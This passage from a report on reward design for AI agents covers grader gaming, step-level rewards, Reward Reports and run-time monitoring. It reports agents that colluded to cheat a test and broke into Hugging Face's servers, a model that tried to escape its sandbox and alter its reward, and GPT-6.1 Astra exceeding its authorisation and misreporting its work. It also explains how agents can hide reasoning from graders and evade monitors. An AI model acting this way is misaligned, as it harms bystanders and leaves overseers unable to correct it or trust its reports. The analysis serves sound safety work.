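Choosing reward weights deliberately can also give poor results. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two language models to draw business-process diagrams, using automatic scores for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. Across 48 configurations, equal weights consistently beat weights that favoured one of the three. Giving one quality extra weight did not improve it and sometimes led a model to produce much the same poor diagram every time. A penalty for invalid diagrams was essential for one model and made no difference to the other, so these findings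 may not carry over to coding agents.

### Grader errors and gaming

A grader that is usually right can still be a poor source of reward, because training makes the responses that it wrongly accepts more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the grader's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $B$ is bias, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Noise tends to average out over many attempts. Bias does not, so a model can raise its score by writing longer answers instead of better ones.

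Mahmoud and colleagues measured this on medical and scientific questions. They trained the same model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three more capable models. Before training, the weak grader wrongly accepted about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones. The researchers then looked at the criteria that the model had newly satisfied, according to its grader, and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

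| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. A designer can make the first mistake less likely by splitting a compound criterion such as "fixes the bug and adds a test" into two.

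Judges without the rubric still preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger grader, although judges using the rubric preferred the trained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content, so the model included more. A coding rubric that lists only desirable features could similarly encourage an agent to add code nobody requested.

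*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of it at each training step. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. The method can't add criteria that the rubric is missing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faults in the rubric before training begins.

An agent's own account of its work can also mislead a grader. Graders have a known bias towards answers that include a claim to have met the requirements. This is one reason to show the grader only the agent's actions and results, not the reasoning it writes before acting.

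Some developers also withhold the reasoning from the grader to keep it useful for monitoring. Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning, "This file is outside the request, but changing it will make the tests pass," and then changes the file. If the grader reads that sentence and deducts reward, the agent can avoid the deduction by leaving the file alone or by changing it without writing the sentence. Training may reinforce either, and the second leaves people with less evidence of what the agent is doing. Withholding the reasoning removes this direct pressure, but the grader may then miss misconduct that shows only in the reasoning. The protection is also partial, because the same network writes the reasoning and the output, so training on the output can still change the reasoning.

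### Rewards for individual steps

A reward at the end of an episode doesn't identify which step caused the problem. If the agent in the date example loses 0.10 for changing two files, GRPO lowers the score of the whole attempt, including the steps where the agent found the bug. A reward for each step could put the penalty on the two edits.

Researchers developed step rewards mainly for mathematics, where people can label each line of a solution. A program can also estimate a step's value by having the model finish the solution many times from that point and counting the correct answers. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard for agents because tasks can run to hundreds of actions, and an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and try again.

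They calculate a step score from two versions of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$) and one from after it ($\pi^*$):

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an action whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 1.39. Oh and colleagues prove that for an optimally trained policy this score equals the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. They use the score after training, for example to choose the best of eight attempts or to find the step where an agent went wrong. The score needs no labels, but it reflects the reward used in training. If that reward did not account for edits outside the request, there is no reason to expect the score to penalize them.

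Rubrics can supply the missing requirements. *SWE-TRACE* uses its rubrics to reward steps, and one criterion is whether the agent keeps repeating checks that don't help. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared rewarding steps with rewarding whole answers, using the same rubrics and grader. On four programming benchmarks, the step rewards raised the pass rate by 0.18 to 1.47 percentage points. These gains are small, and because pass rates only measure whether programs are correct, they don't show whether step rewards improve conduct.

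### Rewards for attention to constraints

Requests often state their constraints explicitly, such as a budget for a trip. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, reward a model for letting the constraints influence its output, without using a grader to judge that influence. They run the model on the full request $x$ and on $x_{\setminus C}$, the same request with the constraints removed, and reward the difference between the two probability distributions:

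$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\ \|\ \pi(y \mid x_{\setminus C})\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a traveller asks for Asian food, and the model has to choose between a Thai restaurant and a steakhouse. Without the constraint, it gives each a probability of 0.5. The divergence is 0.37 if the constraint raises the Thai restaurant's probability to 0.9, and it is also 0.37 if the constraint raises the steakhouse's to 0.9. The extra reward therefore measures how strongly the model responds to the constraint, not whether it obeys, so the task reward has to encourage obedience by rewarding only valid plans.

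Qi and colleagues tested the method on three planning benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Benchmark | Before training | Task reward only | With the constraint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner: plans that meet every constraint | 2.2% | 45.0% | 56.1% |
| BlocksWorld: correct plans for stacking blocks | 31.2% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| T-Eval: accuracy of plans for using tools (F1 score) | 84.2 | 87.3 | 88.1 |

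The gain on TravelPlanner is 20 more valid plans out of 180. On BlocksWorld, removing the goal from the comparison request instead of the constraints lowered the result to 70.4%, below training on the task reward alone. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the constraints in particular, not on sensitivity to just any part of the request. The constraint reward also helped a smaller model that produced no valid plans at first and so learned nothing from the task reward.

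The method works only for constraints that appear in the request. It would also be risky where the task reward doesn't check them. If a coding agent's tests don't check which files it changes, the agent could earn the extra reward by changing more files when told to "leave all other files alone."

### Language-model agents and robots

Sun and colleagues' reward, like the rescue robot's, adds a specification reward to a task reward. In both cases, the agent learned good conduct with little loss in task performance. But the robot had to learn its rules from scratch, while Seed-OSS-36B already followed preferences in 69% of the sessions that counted. Training on the task alone reduced that to 57%. A developer therefore has to preserve the good conduct a model already has, as well as add what is missing.

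A language-model agent can also read its requirements, whereas the rescue robot needed a new reward and training run for each new rule. Sun and colleagues trained one policy for users with different preferences, and it also worked for some preferences that it had not seen in training.

Memory is also less of a problem, because a language model's state contains the conversation so far, as long as it fits in the context window. A reward can therefore depend on whether the agent asked its questions at the beginning, without the extra memory that the household robot needed to alternate between apples and eggs.

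Checking the requirements is often harder. A simulator can measure a robot's distance from a stool exactly, but it's not possible to measure in the same way whether an edit was part of the request or a question was worth asking. Developers can still use exact checks for some rules, such as a list of files the agent may not change, and keep model graders for requirements that need judgement.

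## Responsibility for reward functions in deployed systems

When an agent finishes its task in an unacceptable way, the people it harms usually had no say in its reward. Patients don't decide how the reward for an itch-scratching robot weighs force against reaching the itch, and pedestrians don't set the collision penalty for a self-driving car. They may also be unable to check the reward, because published descriptions can be incomplete, as Knox and colleagues found in driving research. The people who wrote the reward, tested the agent and approved its use were in a better position to foresee the harm.

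Even for them, it can be hard to trace bad behaviour back to a particular reward, as two cases from 2026 illustrate.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

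METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents helped one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack. They most often said they joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The agents had found a general way to cheat within hours, but a published paper about the test had led them to believe, wrongly, that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious.

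The agents were therefore pursuing the score at the expense of the task, which resembles reward hacking, although a test score is not a training reward. They probably learned to go to such lengths in earlier training, where high scores earned reward. In its own technical report, OpenAI lists reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations, and adds that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. METR and Redwood could not test whether earlier training had taught the agents this behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all their data came from a single week.

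An experiment at Anthropic provides the best evidence that flawed rewards can have this effect. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports that Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training environments where reward hacking had occurred or looked possible. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment, attack other companies' systems and alter its own reward function. It had behaved much less badly before this training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the misconduct appeared only in tasks that involved hacking, benchmarks or grading, and the model still refused harmful requests from ordinary users.

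Flawed rewards probably contributed to the July attack, but how much is unknown. Anthropic used a different model and chose environments because they were flawed, and it does not consider reward hacking the only cause of such incidents. In some of its own incidents, evaluators had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The company has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, early signals could have led it to respond sooner. METR now wants companies to log such incidents and investigate how the agents' motives arose from training and deployment, ideally with independent researchers carrying out or reviewing the work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

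One possible improvement to the reward, proposed in *What happened OpenAI and HuggingFace*, is to give an agent the maximum for correctly reporting that a task can't be done. A model and then a person would check the report. The agent that set up the message board for cheating had concluded that its own task had no legitimate solution. If a solution earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an honest agent earns nothing on an impossible task, while an agent whose cheating works one time in ten earns 0.1 on average. Under the proposal, the honest agent would earn 1. However, the check has to be reliable. If it accepts 30% of false reports, an agent with a 20% chance of solving a hard task earns more by reporting that the task is impossible (0.3 on average) than by trying to solve it (0.2).

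### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar trade-off between persistence and restraint with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved after internal tests. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also gave users inaccurate accounts of its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. At the same time, it had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back.

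A reward function that gave credit for finished tasks and too little weight to asking permission could produce this pattern, but so could other changes, such as different training data. OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it shelved the model. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* points out that the original news report did not name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, so outsiders could not judge the size of the problem.

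OpenAI plans to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This suggests the company expects a better reward to help, but it isn't evidence that a bad reward caused the deceptive behaviour. The tests found the fault before any customer could use the model.

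OpenAI has traced at least one fault to a specific reward. Several of its GPT-5 models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026) reports that a reward meant to reinforce a "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers with creature metaphors, and that the pattern then spread through training data. The fault was harmless, but it persisted through several versions of the model before OpenAI published its explanation.

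### Reward Reports

Tracing a fault is easier if designers record what they chose to reward and why. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a standard document for this purpose. It has six parts:

| Part | What the designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and the dates when the reward is in use |
| Optimisation intent | The goal in plain words, the measures in the reward, and known ways of gaming it |
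| Institutional interface | Who has an interest in the system, whose interests the designers left out, and how people can contest a decision |
| Implementation | How the designers built the reward, scaled its terms and measured each one |
| Evaluation | Test results, and how well they predict behaviour in use |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, which events require an early review, and a log of changes |

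The designers also record why they used reinforcement learning instead of alternatives such as hand-written rules. Where possible, they compare the behaviour that other rewards or state descriptions would have produced. A hospital could then learn why the designers rejected a heavier penalty for blocking corridors.

Another entry covers *oversight metrics*, which the designers monitor but leave out of the reward, and gives the designers' reasons for doing so. For a delivery robot, the metrics might include complaints from patients. They can serve as an independent check because the agent has not trained on them.

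A Reward Report differs from older kinds of documentation, such as the "model cards" that describe a model at a single point in time, mainly in its log of changes. Each entry records what changed after deployment and what prompted the change. A measurement outside a safe range can trigger a review, as can a demand from a group with the power to call for an audit. If OpenAI had decided in advance that communication between supposedly isolated agents required a halt, the staff on call in June would have had less to decide, though a written trigger works only if people act on it.

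It is unclear whether any company writes Reward Reports for its own products. The published examples come from Gilbert and colleagues and cover a game-playing program, film recommendations, traffic control and BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot whose designers helped the group interpret its documentation. The BlenderBot report raises questions including how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public use.

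### What developers disclose

Developers publish long safety documents, but these can be vague about rewards. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment partly to improvements in "our grading during reinforcement learning". Customers learn that the grading changed, but not which behaviour is now rewarded more or less. Developers are more open about results. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that documents accompanying recent Anthropic and OpenAI models report that the models hack their rewards.

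Anthropic has also disclosed how common faults were in its training. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and reviewed them. ITmedia reports that more than 10% of the environments had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings. Two months earlier, the company had undone three days of training after finding signs of reward hacking. These figures give outsiders more information than a general assurance would, although they don't show which faults affected the finished model.

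Publishing every detail of a reward has a drawback, because agents can read those details too. The July agents got their mistaken belief about the scorer from a public paper. A developer could give auditors the full grading rules and publish only a description of the behaviour the rules reward.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI has since proposed that developers be required to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear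 power.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks, tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and check training data both by hand and with AI agents, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them can veto the training run, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

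These rules would make it much clearer who had approved a flawed reward. But all the managers work for the company that wants to release the model, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not deployment. A safety case also serves a different purpose from a Reward Report. Its writers argue that the risk is acceptable, so they may have no reason to mention a harmless but inconvenient reward or the alternatives they rejected.

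### Whose specification counts

A reward function can match its designer's wishes exactly and still be wrong for other people. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* argues that specifying a reward often amounts to making public policy. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of Los Gatos, California, where navigation software sent drivers along a shortcut and caused congestion on suburban roads.

Suppose that routing software finds a shortcut through a town that saves 200 drivers 3 minutes each and delays 50 residents by 8 minutes each. If the reward counts only the drivers, the shortcut gains 600 minutes. Counting the residents reduces the gain to 200 minutes, but the software still sends drivers through the town. The residents may feel that their street should not carry through traffic, however much time it saves. They would need a limit on traffic, and a designer cannot choose on technical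 grounds between that limit and maximizing the net time saved.

For many products, the law can set limits that the operator may not exceed for the sake of other goals, the operator can set rules within those limits, and users can choose within those rules. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users flagged as high-risk, regardless of what those users want. This ordering works less well when no law covers the case or when two regulators disagree.

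The order leaves out bystanders unless someone else represents them. Hugging Face was neither the user nor the operator of the agents that attacked it. User feedback may not reveal harm to bystanders, because a driver who saves 3 minutes has no reason to complain about the residents' delay. A Reward Report requires designers to name the interests they have left out and to explain how people can contest the system's decisions. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* also proposes letting third parties audit these choices and challenge them in court.

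Current regulation covers only some of these conflicts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses catastrophic risks under Californian law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. A coding agent that changes the wrong file is far too minor a problem to count as either, so the user has to rely on the contract or the developer's own standards. Outsiders can also try to restrict training itself, as Florida's attorney general has done by asking a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Such an order could halt training, but it wouldn't by itself determine what the models should be rewarded for.

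### When requirements change after training

A trained policy doesn't use its reward function to choose actions. If a hospital rewrites the reward function for a robot it has already deployed, the robot behaves as before until someone retrains it or changes the rules it operates under.

The requirement can also become outdated because the robot succeeds. Suppose a robot blocks a corridor on 1% of trips, which the hospital considers acceptable. At 20 trips a day, it blocks a corridor about once in five days. Staff find the robot so useful that they start sending it on 200 trips a day, and it now blocks a corridor about twice a day. The robot still meets its limit, but patients and staff encounter the problem ten times as often. The hospital would have noticed the change if it had required a review whenever the robot blocked a corridor more than once a day.

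Gilbert and colleagues use the term *exogenous feedback* for changes in the wider setting that occur in response to the system. They distinguish it from *control feedback*, in which a fixed policy reacts to what it observes, and *behaviour feedback*, in which new data or rewards change the policy. Designers can't include every exogenous effect in the reward, because they would have to predict how people will react to a system that does not yet exist.

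A deployed system may shape the data it is later retrained on, so frequent retraining isn't a complete solution. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, software sends more police patrols to areas with more recorded arrests. The patrols record further arrests there, and the next version of the software sends still more patrols. Someone has to review the objective as well as update the model.

A language-model agent can sometimes follow a new requirement from an operator's instruction without retraining, but this depends on what the agent learned in training. GPT-6.1 Astra's tests raised this concern, since a limit on an agent's authority has little effect if the agent doesn't reliably respect such limits.

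### Rules and human review at run time

A rule that a separate program enforces doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to obey. A controller can cut a robot's power above a certain force, whatever reward the robot was trained on, and the hospital can lower the limit the same day. If a model appears to be trying to leave its test environment, a classifier that Anthropic now uses blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI also relies heavily on containment during research because, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

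Human review can catch problems that no rule anticipated, but people need time and may judge wrongly. Since the July incident, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring that raises these alerts adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in a later incident, on 20 September, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Large volumes of work are also hard to review. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes it as impractical for a person to review 10,000 lines of complex code written by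 a superior programmer.

Requirements learned in training can affect every action without delay, including in situations for which nobody wrote a rule. There is some evidence that such training works. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to read and reason about a written specification against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

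However, rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. A user can't inspect trained behaviour the way an engineer can inspect a force limit. Trained behaviour is more dependable where requirements are stable and situations vary too much for explicit rules, but an external limit is safer where a single breach would do serious harm and a program can detect the breach in time.

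Training an agent to follow a rule and also monitoring it for breaches gives the most protection if the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose that an agent breaks a rule in 0.4% of tasks and a monitor misses 10% of the breaches. In 100,000 tasks, the agent breaks the rule 400 times and the monitor misses 40 of these breaches. If the agent has learned to break the rule only in ways that the monitor can't detect, the monitor could miss all 400.

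Penalising an agent whenever a monitor detects a hack may teach it hacks that the monitor misses, as Hu and colleagues explain. They propose confining what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. The method also prevented some hacks that the monitors could not detect, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors. Until such methods work on larger models, a developer who wants an independent check should exclude at least one monitor's results from the reward.
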